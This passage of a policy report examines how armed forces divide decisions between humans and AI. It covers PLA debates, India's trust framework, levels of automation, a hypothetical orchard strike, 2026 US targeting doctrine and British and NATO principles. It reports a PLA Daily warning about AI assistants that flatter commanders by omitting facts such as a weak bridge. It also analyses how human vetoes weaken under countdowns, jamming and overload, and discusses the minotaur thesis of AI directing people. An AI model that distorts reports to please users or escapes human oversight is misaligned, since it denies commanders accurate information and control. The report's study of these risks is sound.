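| Strategic | Assist only | Senior appointments, when to start and stop fighting, and weapons that can cause mass casualties |

Yuan and colleagues class target selection and permission to attack as tactical decisions, and write that the transfer of this authority to AI is already accelerating. In their scheme, a missile-defence battery could fire without human approval, but only people could decide to start the war. In 2015, Robert Work also accepted machine decisions where people are too slow, but he said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force. Yuan and colleagues set no such general limit.

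Li Minghai, of the National Defense University, would have people make the decisions that need some artistry and machines process large volumes of data. He also expects that AI could make strategic decisions without human involvement if neural networks advance far enough. That contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who want people to keep the final say on strategy however quickly the technology improves.

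The disagreement continued in 2023. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory that *PLA Daily* published that year, 132 of which discussed the military use of AI. Some of these articles predict three phases. In the first, a commander asks a language model about past wars that resemble his own. In the second, the model drafts reconnaissance plans, fire plans and whole operational plans from his guidance, much as the river-crossing assistant does. In the third, AI dominates decisions from planning through combat.

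The articles cite AI's high scores on the American bar exam and other tests as evidence that it will get that far. This evidence is weak because exams, like chess, are poor models of war. Other articles from the same year call for a human in the loop and predict that people will dominate the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

A *PLA Daily* article on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI must work with human decision-makers, "enhancing rather than replacing human agency", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). This is almost exactly what augmented intelligence means. But the article also recommended that commanders plan and AI execute under human oversight, as Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) reports. Such oversight could mean that an officer must approve every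 strike, or only that an officer is able to stop one.

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, measured how often the newspaper publishes such assurances by searching more than 145,000 articles for combinations of keywords. The number of articles that explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the share of them containing the assurance rose only from about 5 per cent to 6 per cent.

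The usual justification is that only a person can bear the risk and responsibility of war. This argument does not depend on the machine being worse at the task, so better AI would not undermine it.

### Doubts about the machines

Chinese specialists worry about many of the same weaknesses as Western specialists do. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of them and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Some specialists call explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI, and fear that officers will not trust recommendations they cannot understand. Others fear automation bias, in which officers rely on the systems too much. One article warns against using algorithms that are hard to explain in nuclear command or early warning.

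China has particular difficulty getting data because it has not fought a war in over four decades. Its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat, so a system trained on them may behave differently in battle. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy add that staff still record some military data on paper and seldom digitise it. Several specialists also complain that testing standards are weak, and point out that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might encounter.

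Bresnick cautions that many of the writers he studied lack access to secret programmes, and that censorship may have removed some views. The articles he reviewed also predate the current language models, but more recent work has reached a similar conclusion. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles and found that many PLA decision-makers were starting to recognise major challenges in integrating AI.

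In the January *PLA Daily* article *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong and Hu (2025) ask whether humans could give artificial general intelligence (AI on a par with people) the authority to fire. Hu designed the PLA's first large-scale computer war-gaming system. Rong and Hu write that the weapons will deter an enemy much less if humans keep this authority, but that machines will decide who lives and dies if humans give it up. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, although they doubt that people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves.

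Another concern is flattery. According to Liu Zhen of the *South China Morning Post*, a 2026 *PLA Daily* article warned that AI models that alter facts to suit their users could damage command decisions and the way people and machines work together. The river-crossing assistant, for example, might learn that its commander favours bold attacks and stop mentioning the weak bridge.

Lim describes a risk that officers who fear a purge will exaggerate how ready their units are, and that a decision-support system will then learn from their reports. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar are less exposed because they do not depend on what officers choose to report. *PLA Daily* often publishes articles on poor training data and on false reporting, but no article in Lim's collection connects the two. Lim notes that PLA authors may see the danger but be unable to say so in print.

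### India's criteria for trustworthy AI

India has set out explicit criteria for trust in military AI. The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024) reports that General Anil Chauhan, the Chief of Defence Staff, and Samir Kamat, the head of the government's defence research organisation, launched a framework called Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in October 2024. It comes with guidelines for the armed forces and has five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Vision IAS's *Framework for integrating trustworthy AI into defense operations launched* (2024), a summary for exam candidates, describes it as a risk-based assessment with detailed criteria.

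Chauhan said that systems must work as intended and withstand attacks by adversaries, according to Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare*. For the river-crossing assistant, this would mean reading the fuel reports correctly and coping when the enemy plants a false report about a bridge.

The five principles concern the quality of the system more than the way people use it, so an AI assistant could satisfy all five while a tired officer accepted every plan it produced. Human control, explainability and accountability are not among the principles, though the detailed criteria may cover them. India addressed the human role separately in a 2025 submission to the United Nations, in which it called human judgment and oversight "essential" to reducing risks and complying with the law of war.

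It is also unclear how complete the framework is. Chauhan and Kamat launched it in October 2024, but the government still described India as "developing" it in a 2025 submission to the UN.

### Do rivals intend to remove people?

Ross Coffman, the now-retired US Army general who compared robots to working dogs, told Task & Purpose in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI. His example was a weapon with a sensor that detects movement and fires automatically. He cited no document or specific weapon as evidence.

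Coffman's claim also depends on which decision he means. In his example, a gun that fires at anything that moves removes a person from one decision, but officers may still choose where to put it, when to switch it on and whether to fight at all. A country that wants such guns may therefore still want human commanders.

There is good evidence that China wants to keep the first option open. Yuan and colleagues would permit machines to attack in some tactical cases. Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* quotes a *PLA Daily* plan to move uncrewed vehicles gradually from direct human operation to a fully autonomous mode and then to a "self-adaptive" one.

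China's diplomatic position allows some autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China would ban a weapon only if it has all five of these features: it is lethal, allows no human intervention, cannot be switched off, has indiscriminate effects, and evolves beyond control. A drone that hunted tanks without approval but had an off switch would not be banned, provided that people were involved in some "appropriate" way.

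The case that China wants to replace its commanders with AI rests mainly on motive. Lim reports that Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argue that Chinese leaders distrust a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps and may turn to AI to compensate. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, raises the possibility that AI in command could help overcome disloyalty. In January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of two of the PLA's most senior generals, and by August five of the six members Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. Lim suggests that Xi may be betting on technology to make up for the losses.

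The PLA's procurement requests fit this theory but don't prove it. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of these requests from 2023 and 2024, covering command, intelligence and targeting. A request shows what the PLA wants to buy, but not whether it received a working product or who would make the decisions, although a decision-support system still requires a person to decide.

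The South China Morning Post reports that researchers at China's National Defense University gave an AI commander supreme authority over forces from every branch of the PLA, but only in computer war games. They confined the system to a laboratory at the same college where Rong and Hu work. The experiment shows interest in what such a commander could do, and the confinement suggests that the researchers also saw a risk.

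The PLA has, however, repeatedly promised that a commander will have the final say. These promises could be insincere, and Lim treats them as evidence of what the institution has committed itself to, not of what officers believe. But if the PLA were preparing to replace its officers, it would have little reason to spend eight years telling them in its own newspaper that they are irreplaceable. Pressure to rely on AI may still grow. In *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, Liu reports that a 2026 *PLA Daily* commentary cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in urging faster integration of AI.

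The evidence supports the claim that some Chinese authors want machines to make certain attack decisions, and that China is protecting its freedom to build weapons that can make them. It does not show that China plans to remove people from command.

None of this can be assumed of Russia, which has its own forces and military debate. Coffman's claim may be true there, but testing it would require Russian orders, manuals or professional articles on what AI may decide in a headquarters and who approves an attack by a robotic unit, and he cited none. Russia voted against a 2025 UN resolution on autonomous weapons, but so did the United States, so the vote does not show that Russia alone wants people out of the decision.

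Comparisons between countries must also allow for secrecy. A *PLA Daily* article and a US Army manual differ in authority, so comparing them directly can make an officer's speculation look like a national plan. No one can establish from public articles which country is ahead. Most of the Chinese specialists in Bresnick's study thought the United States was leading, while American officials worried that China would overtake it.

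Translation also introduces errors. The Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a plan to spread ordinary software through the economy can look like a race to build a machine as intelligent as a person. Specialists even disagree about what Xi said at the 2017 Communist Party congress. Bresnick writes that Xi urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization, while Takagi writes that nobody mentioned the concept there.

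## How is work divided between human and machine, and which of them leads?

Engineers use three main methods to divide work between a person and a machine. They can rate how much the machine decides on a scale of ten levels, set that level separately for each stage of a task, or design around how the two depend on each other. None of these methods settles who should lead. American and British officials say that people lead, but the US joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions and a person monitors them.

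### The ten levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were studying undersea robots. Signals sent through water are slow and carry little data, so an operator on a ship cannot steer the robot's every movement. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of ten ways to divide decisions between the operator and the machine. The table gives the scale roughly as Sheridan published it with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, and applies it to an officer whose brigade is hunting a rocket launcher.

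| Level | What the computer does | In the hunt for the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The officer searches the video and plans the attack herself |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | It lists every weapon in range |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists the three best weapons |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends one artillery battery |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the person approves | The battery gets the order when she presses "approve" |
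| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The battery gets the order after 60 seconds unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | She learns of the attack when the battery fires |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | She learns of it if she checks the log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the event for reporting | She learns of it if the software rates it as important |
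| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | She has no part in it |

The officer is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7 onward, she may be able to prevent the next attack but can no longer prevent the current one.

Armed forces already accept high levels of automation for self-defence. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, says automatic air defence systems respond to incoming missiles faster than a human operator can, and cites an estimate that 89 countries have them. Britain's Phalanx gun, for example, works at about level 6 or 7 once its crew has switched it to automatic.

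A single number leaves out a lot. At level 6, the officer could have five seconds or five hours to veto, and might have a clear picture of the orchard or only a red dot on a map. The scale also seems to imply that a machine can do more only if the person controls less. Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, argued in 2020 that designers can provide a lot of both automation and human control. A modern camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture. The National Academies also complain that people have misread the levels as a conflict between human and AI control. In Sheridan's own idea of supervisory control, a person sets the goals, watches the system and steps in when something goes wrong.

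Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle adapted the scale for British planners in a May 2024 concept note, which the UK Ministry of Defence's concepts centre released unedited. They describe a continuum from human-only to machine-only decisions, on which a decision's place depends on the situation, time, data, technology, law, risk and trust. This is better than fixing one level for each system, because the same software could reasonably have more freedom over open sea than over a town.

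### The four stages of a task

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made a different repair in 2000. They divided a task into four stages and proposed that designers choose a level of automation for each one:

- acquiring information, such as pointing a camera or switching on a radar;
- analysing it, such as classifying a vehicle or predicting where it will go;
- choosing what to do;
- acting on the choice.

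Rating automation separately for acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting distinguishes systems that a single number would confuse. Project Maven automates much of the acquiring and analysing but does not fire weapons. A fire-and-forget missile automates the last stage, because it steers itself to a target that a person has chosen. Phalanx, on its automatic setting, automates all four stages.

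Parasuraman and his colleagues wanted designers to judge automation at each stage by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a mistake would do. When mistakes are dangerous, this reasoning usually favours automating the collection and analysis of information more than the decision. Under most official promises about military AI, software likewise processes the data and a commander makes the decision.

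The method is weak because each stage depends on the one before. If the software that analyses the video misses a farmhouse beside the orchard, the officer can choose freely among three attacks, but all of them endanger a family she doesn't know about. The analysis has already determined much of the result, even though a person formally controls the most important stage.

Automating the early stages can also leave people too little time to examine each choice, even when the choice itself is not automated, as with the drone analyst's nine seconds per box. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that oversight can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement in name while incentives, automation bias and opaque systems undermine it in practice. A chart of the four stages would not show whether oversight had been weakened in these ways.

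### Coactive design

Matthew Johnson, a robotics researcher, and his colleagues objected to dividing the work first and connecting the parts afterwards. In coactive design, the approach they published in 2014, engineers start by identifying where the human and machine partners depend on each other. They break the task into small parts and list the abilities each part needs. For each ability, they record in a table whether each partner can do the job alone, do it unreliably, only contribute, or not do it at all, and whether the other partner could help. The gaps in the table show what the interface has to support.

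For example, a drone might be good at following a launcher along a road but lose it under trees. The officer can't fly the drone as smoothly, but she can see from a map that the orchard has only one exit wide enough for a lorry. Neither would track the launcher well alone, so the designers have to give them a way to combine what they know. Johnson and his colleagues set three requirements for this:

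- Each partner must be observable, so the officer can see that the drone has lost sight of the vehicle and is only estimating its position.
- Each must be predictable, so she knows that the drone will now fly in widening circles.
- Each must be directable, so she can tell it to watch the exit instead.

The requirements apply in both directions. The drone's software needs some record of what the officer is doing, or the drone might fly off just as she starts to examine the picture.

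Johnson's team used the method to prepare for a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and won. Operators in the competition controlled a simulated humanoid robot through a limited communications link. The win is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much of the team's success came from the design method and how much from the skill of its engineers.

Coactive design explains how partners can work together but not which of them should make the final decision. A drone could be observable, predictable and directable and still attack at level 7. Systems that learn are also hard to predict. Walker and Smeddle warn that even access to a system's source code may not be enough to predict its outputs, particularly when it interacts with other AI systems in a changing environment, as it would in war. A person also needs enough time to direct the machine.

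### One attack, started in two ways

American doctrine has long divided the pursuit of a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means to establish exactly what and where the target is, and "target" means to choose a way of attacking it and get approval. Suppose the brigade's commander wants to destroy rocket launchers, and one of them is in the orchard beside the farmhouse.

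When a person starts each action, an intelligence officer picks the orchard and sends a drone to search it. The detector marks a vehicle under the trees. She asks for a radar image to confirm what the vehicle is and get its coordinates, then tells the drone to stay with it. An artillery officer compares the weapons in range and estimates the danger to the farmhouse. The commander consults a legal adviser and approves the plan, and the battery fires on his order. Afterwards the intelligence officer sends the drone back to look at the damage. AI may have helped with every step, but the process stops if a person doesn't start the next one.

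When AI starts the actions, the commander gives most of his instructions in advance, as settings for the types of vehicle, the area, the hours and the greatest acceptable risk to civilians. Software detects fresh tyre tracks in an image and sends a drone to the orchard. It requests the radar image, works out the coordinates and sends a second drone when the first runs low on power. It then selects a battery, estimates the danger to the farmhouse and shows the intelligence officer a 60-second countdown. If she does nothing, the battery gets the order to fire. If the software later rates the launcher as only damaged, it starts another countdown.

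| Step | How a person stops it when people start each action | How a person stops it when AI starts each action | What the monitor needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Does not send the drone | Recalls the drone or closes the area to it | Where the software is searching, and what prompted it |
| Fix | Does not ask for the radar image | Rejects the identification | Which sensors agree, how old their data are, and what else the vehicle could be |
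| Track | Lets the vehicle go | Orders the drone to break off | Whether this is still the same vehicle after it has passed under trees |
| Target | Withholds approval | Cancels before the countdown ends | How long is left, who is nearby, and what the software has not checked |
| Engage | Does not give the order to fire | Calls off the battery, if there is still time | Whether the cancellation has arrived, and whether the weapon can still be diverted |
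| Assess | Does not order a second attack | Cancels the second countdown | Whether rescuers or civilians have arrived since the first |

Under the earlier arrangement, several people could each stop an attack by withholding approval. Now the attack goes ahead unless someone vetoes it in time. That power belongs mainly to one monitor, who has to notice the problem, understand it and act before a deadline. Nobody can call back ordinary shells once the battery has fired them.

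The two arrangements also fail differently when the person has too much to do. Suppose the intelligence officer needs 40 seconds to check a proposed attack properly, and two 60-second countdowns begin together. She finishes the first check in time, but the battery gets its order for the second attack 20 seconds before she can finish checking it. If people start each action instead, the second attack waits for her check, and the launcher may escape.

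The monitor also needs reasons to cancel a bad attack, whereas a commander who approves one can ask his staff to convince him. The software that proposed the attack may not have searched for reasons against it. If the software has no category for a house where a family is eating lunch, a full account of its evidence about the launcher won't help her. She needs an independent source, such as her own view of the video, a current map or a unit nearby.

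Some of the power also shifts to whoever chooses the machine's settings before the attack. Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) declares the requirement for a person to approve every lethal attack "effectively dead" after the war in Ukraine. It proposes that commanders instead exercise their responsibility by choosing the drone's program and marking on a map where it may operate. This could work well on a stretch of front line that civilians have left, but less well at the orchard, where the family may come home hours after the commander set the limits.

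Jamming makes the settings even more important, because an enemy who blocks the radio link also blocks the monitor's command to cancel. Designers must decide beforehand whether a system that loses contact should continue or abort. In Ukraine, AI-guided drones are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

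A brigade doesn't have to give software the same authority to start an attack as to stop one. The National Academies cite two useful questions about any autonomous function: whom is it autonomous from, and what is it autonomous to do? A spacecraft that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has a lot of autonomy, but only to protect itself. Similarly, the brigade could let software cancel any attack on its own, for example when a bus enters the target area, but let only a person start one. This gives up some speed but ensures that no attack happens unless a person acts.

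### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. The text is unclassified but unpublished. The only public edition dates from 2018, and there was another update in September 2024. Bloomberg News reporters reviewed the new edition, and their account, which NDTV republished, is the main public source on it. Readers without a copy of the doctrine cannot check the quotations in context.

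A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

"Human monitoring" could describe several arrangements that give a person very different power to stop an attack. AI could start an action that a person must then approve (level 5), act unless a person objects, as in the countdown at the orchard, or act while a person merely watches. The quoted words also define "in the loop" by who starts an action, whereas the usual test is whether the system can proceed without a person. By that test, AI could start every attack while a person remained in the loop, provided that each attack still needed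 her approval.

The passage is also closer to a concept than to doctrine, because its chapter covers what the force "may require". It shows what the Joint Staff is willing to put in an official publication and may influence what the services buy and practise, but it does not by itself authorise a commander to let software begin an attack.

The new edition warns that relying exclusively on AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, though Bloomberg found that it does not supply any. It also cautions against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on earlier efforts to automate targeting says that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking or proactive communications". Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas, and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use.

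These warnings conflict with the forecast unless the guidelines are in place before it comes true. The writers also expect AI to shorten the time from detecting a target to firing at it and to speed up operations, both of which leave a monitor less time for the oversight they want.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official said its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon also announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

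The reply and the doctrine can both be accurate, because the official described the present and the chapter is about the future. But the official's reply didn't say whether the Pentagon intends to make the change, which decisions count as "critical", or what counts as AI. The US Navy's Phalanx guns can select incoming missiles and fire at them once a crew has switched the guns to automatic, so the official's statement is true only if it excludes that kind of automation.

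The Pentagon's separate policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, would govern such systems. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the same month as Bloomberg's report, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

Doctrine for the individual services has begun to follow the joint text. The US Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) lists a revised targeting publication, released on 1 May, that incorporates updates from the joint doctrine, including 50 revised definitions. The revision also adds requirements for reducing and responding to civilian harm, and treats dynamic targeting as a process instead of a type of mission. The summary of the revision doesn't mention AI, although the summary for countering weapons of mass destruction does. The targeting summary is short and may omit details,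 but there is no evidence in it that the Air Force has turned the joint chapter's forecast into instructions for its own targeting staff.

According to Bloomberg, some targeting specialists hope that more automation will prevent mistakes. They suggest that software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. The software would be able to interrupt an attack but not start one. At the orchard, it might find the farmhouse that the detector had missed.

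### British policy on human involvement

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence also maintains that it has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", according to Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*.

At the end of May 2026, the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining whether people should always choose the targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, told the newspaper, "I always say there must be a human in the loop" (quoted in the blog post *Lethal strikes without human approval*, 2026). But he thought Britain needed to be able to remove the human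 in exceptional circumstances, because its adversaries would not observe the same limits. He also told the newspaper that this did not contradict official policy and that Britain would keep strict rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Greek financial newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos.

Carns may be right that his view fits the policy, which shows how flexible the policy is. "Context-appropriate" involvement could mean that an officer approves each strike, or that she sets the area and target types in the morning and then leaves the system alone. There is a strong reason for the looser reading when a ship is under missile attack, which may last less than a minute, but not when the target is a launcher that has been in an orchard all day.

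His argument about adversaries is weaker. An enemy's willingness to accept more mistakes does not show that removing people makes one's own attacks more effective. That willingness would matter if the enemy's machines were so fast that a force requiring human approval always lost, which is much more plausible for air defence than for most ground attacks.

It is not clear that the rules have changed. *Armi autonome, il Regno Unito apre all'uccisione senza controllo umano*, an article on the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, states that the ministry began reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February, but it is weak evidence for an official review. Andy Burnham has since become Britain's prime minister. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that his government has signed partnerships on military AI with Ukraine and the United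 States, and urges it to add safeguards such as mandatory testing.

Meanwhile the ministry is buying software for the stage at which a person is supposed to lead. In January 2026 it named 26 companies that will develop decision-support tools for Asgard, a programme to help the Army find and strike targets faster and farther away. The contracts concentrate on the "Decide" part of the ministry's "Sense-Decide-Effect" cycle. Asgard is related to the wider Digital Targeting Web, which is meant to connect sensors, "deciders" and weapons across all the services. Noah Sylvia writes in RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* that the government promised a basic version of the web in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The people behind the web want to sense, understand, decide, effect and assess "at a pace that overwhelms adversaries".

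A force can act faster without letting software begin attacks. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by Robert Tollast, Sylvia and Matthew Savill, recommends delegating authority differently as well as improving technology. If a captain at the front can approve a strike that used to need a general's approval, the decision takes less time and a person still makes it. The captain may know less about the wider consequences but could be closer to the evidence.

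*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, published by War on the Rocks, argues that Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also use AI targeting at machine speed. It recommends that allied governments redesign oversight and agree now on which judgments humans must make. That is better than promising a human in the loop without specifying what that person must be able to do, although governments will still have to accept the delay those judgments cause.

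### Tool or teammate?

In 2007, Stanford communication researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned whether a robot could be a teammate. Members of a good human team share an understanding of the task and of each other, and they put the team's goal ahead of their own. Groom and Nass argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates. They preferred designs that use the differences between people and robots over designs that make robots imitate human colleagues.

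Shneiderman has the opposite worry, that people will trust the machine too much. He asked in 2021 whether designers could build machines that match the image of a perfect teammate, or whether users would be "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers to call the machines supertools, tele-bots or active appliances, names that make clear that a person is in control and the machine serves her goals.

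The orchard example shows why it could matter whether a machine is called a teammate or a tool. A human colleague who noticed the farmhouse would mention it, even if her orders were only to look for launchers. A vehicle detector would not, because it has no category for houses and doesn't care about the outcome. An officer who thinks of the detector as a teammate may be reassured when it doesn't report a house, while one who thinks of it as a tool is more likely to remember that nobody has checked for houses.

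The National Academies' committee accepts that these arguments have merit but defends the idea of a team. It points out that armed forces have long worked with dogs, birds and other animals, so the members of a military team need not all be human. A soldier's gun, helmet and map are not teammates, even though he depends on them, because they have no role of their own to coordinate with his. An AI system could be a teammate if it works interdependently with people and has some autonomy in carrying out its part. The committee rejects the assumption that teammates must be equal in ability, responsibility or authority, and believes that people should be in charge.

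The comparison with animals shows that a team can include nonhuman members, but it doesn't show that software can be one of them. A search dog can become afraid, and its handler can learn to recognize that fear. The committee makes a better argument about design. It concedes that current AI falls well short of being an effective teammate, but wants to use the idea of a teammate to set design goals, such as mutual support and a shared picture of the task. A detector that gave an unprompted warning about a farmhouse would meet one of those goals. Shneiderman could want the same feature but consider it part of a tool, like a warning light.

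Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) write in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with two co-authors from the US Army's research laboratory, that machines must become "effective teammates rather than mere tools", but they offer little argument for this. They also rate human-machine teaming as needing high human involvement and only low to medium autonomy, which is close to Shneiderman's position. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the word "teammate". The practical question is whether the word leads soldiers to expect more than the machine can do, which an armed force could test.

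### Centaurs and minotaurs

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argued in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023) that future teams are more likely to be minotaurs, in which AI directs people, than centaurs, in which people direct machines.

The argument depends on which human abilities machines will match first. AI has advanced quickly at analysing data and choosing between options, while robots still have trouble with stairs, mud and doors. Armies already have many soldiers who can handle all three. If software becomes better at tactics before robots become better at moving through a ruined building, an army that wants to win will let the software direct the people. Refusing to do so might even seem wrong if units that followed the software's orders suffered fewer casualties.

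Some evidence supports the argument for minotaurs, teams in which AI directs humans. The US Army's experimental platoon had much more trouble with its ground robots than with its drones. This suggests that the physical weakness of machines is a good reason to expect minotaurs in buildings and trenches, but not in the air. The argument that AI will be fit to lead is weaker, because victories in chess and other games are poor evidence that software can command a battle.

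Defenders of teaming answer that the person should be in charge for both ethical and practical reasons. The National Academies' committee notes that people are legally and morally responsible for what they do, and that they work better when they are closely engaged. It also cites a principle from NASA researchers that the human operator should direct how functions are reallocated as conditions change. For example, a commander could let software give soldiers their routes for an hour and then take the job back.

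This is a good reply to anyone who thinks minotaurs would be desirable, but Sparrow and Henschke are predicting that they will emerge. A commander may keep the power to take a job back from a machine but never use it, because each use slows his unit. Requiring the partners to be interdependent does not exclude minotaurs either, since software that directs soldiers depends on them completely.

A team can also be a centaur and a minotaur at once. In the version of the orchard attack that AI starts, the intelligence officer supervises the software, but the soldiers at the battery load and fire on its orders, so it is in effect their superior. They will need to know whether they may question an order and whom to call if they see a reason not to fire.

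Software could come to lead military decisions even while humans are formally in charge. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton argues that how people and machines interact may matter more than which has formal authority. AI works with things that can be counted, such as vehicles destroyed and shells used. It is much worse at judging whether a surprise attack will make an enemy commander panic. Staffs that rely on it may therefore drift towards wars of attrition without any officer having chosen that strategy. Layton suggests that this may have contributed to the static fighting in Ukraine from 2023, when Ukrainian forces made growing use of a decision-support system called Delta, but he calls the link "conceivable, but unprovable". Minefields and surveillance drones explain the stalemate at least as well. Layton recommends that designers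 deliberately set how much weight the machine's contribution should have in each kind of decision, rather than leaving it to habit.

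## Which principles have armed forces and states adopted?

The US Department of Defense, NATO and Britain's Ministry of Defence adopted similar lists of principles for military AI between 2020 and 2022. All three say that people should stay responsible, systems should be reliable, and developers should reduce unintended bias. In 2026 the Trump administration set different priorities for American forces, apparently without withdrawing the American list. Many states have also endorsed joint statements on military AI, but none is legally binding. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons produced a plan to write an instrument by 2028, but no agreement on whether it will be legally binding.

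### The American, NATO and British lists

The American list came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, which consulted experts for more than a year. The department adopted the board's proposal almost unchanged in February 2020, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*. The Pentagon's AI office claims in CDAO's *Responsible AI* that no other military had adopted ethical principles for AI before. The department committed itself to AI that is:

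- responsible, meaning that staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using it;
- equitable, meaning that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias;
- traceable, meaning that the relevant staff understand the technology well enough, and that others can audit its methods, data sources and documentation;
- reliable, meaning that it has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life;
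- governable, meaning that it does its intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and has a means of disengagement or deactivation in case it behaves in an unintended way.

Mobility Engineering's *DOD Plans for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, reaffirmed the five principles in a May 2021 memorandum. She added six tenets, which concern the organisation more than the software: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and the workforce. "Traceable" describes a property that the drone analyst's vehicle detector should have. Under "requirements validation", officials should write such properties into the documents that set out what the force wants to buy, so that a supplier has to provide them. "Warfighter trust" covers the analyst's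 training and the tests and monitoring that show her when the detector is reliable.

NATO's defence ministers endorsed six "principles of responsible use" in October 2021 as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. Britain followed in June 2022 with five principles in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*.

| Subject | United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Britain, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
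| Law | No separate principle | Lawfulness, including humanitarian and human rights law as applicable | No separate principle |
| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Understanding the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Dependable performance | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
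| Control and switching off | Governable | Governability | No separate principle; human control comes under responsibility |
| Effects on people | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centricity |

The American and British lists have no separate principle on law because both governments treat obedience to the law as the starting point. NATO's ministers reused much of the American wording, including "appropriate levels of judgment and care". They also named explainability, a word the American principles do not contain. Only Britain requires an assessment of the good and bad effects a system will have on people throughout its life.

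Principles with similar names can require different things. The American principle of traceability requires staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how its developers built it. An analyst using an image detector might meet this standard if she knew that its developers had trained it mostly on daylight images of desert roads. Britain also requires the relevant people to understand a system's outputs, so she would need to know what a score of 67 per cent for "truck" means.

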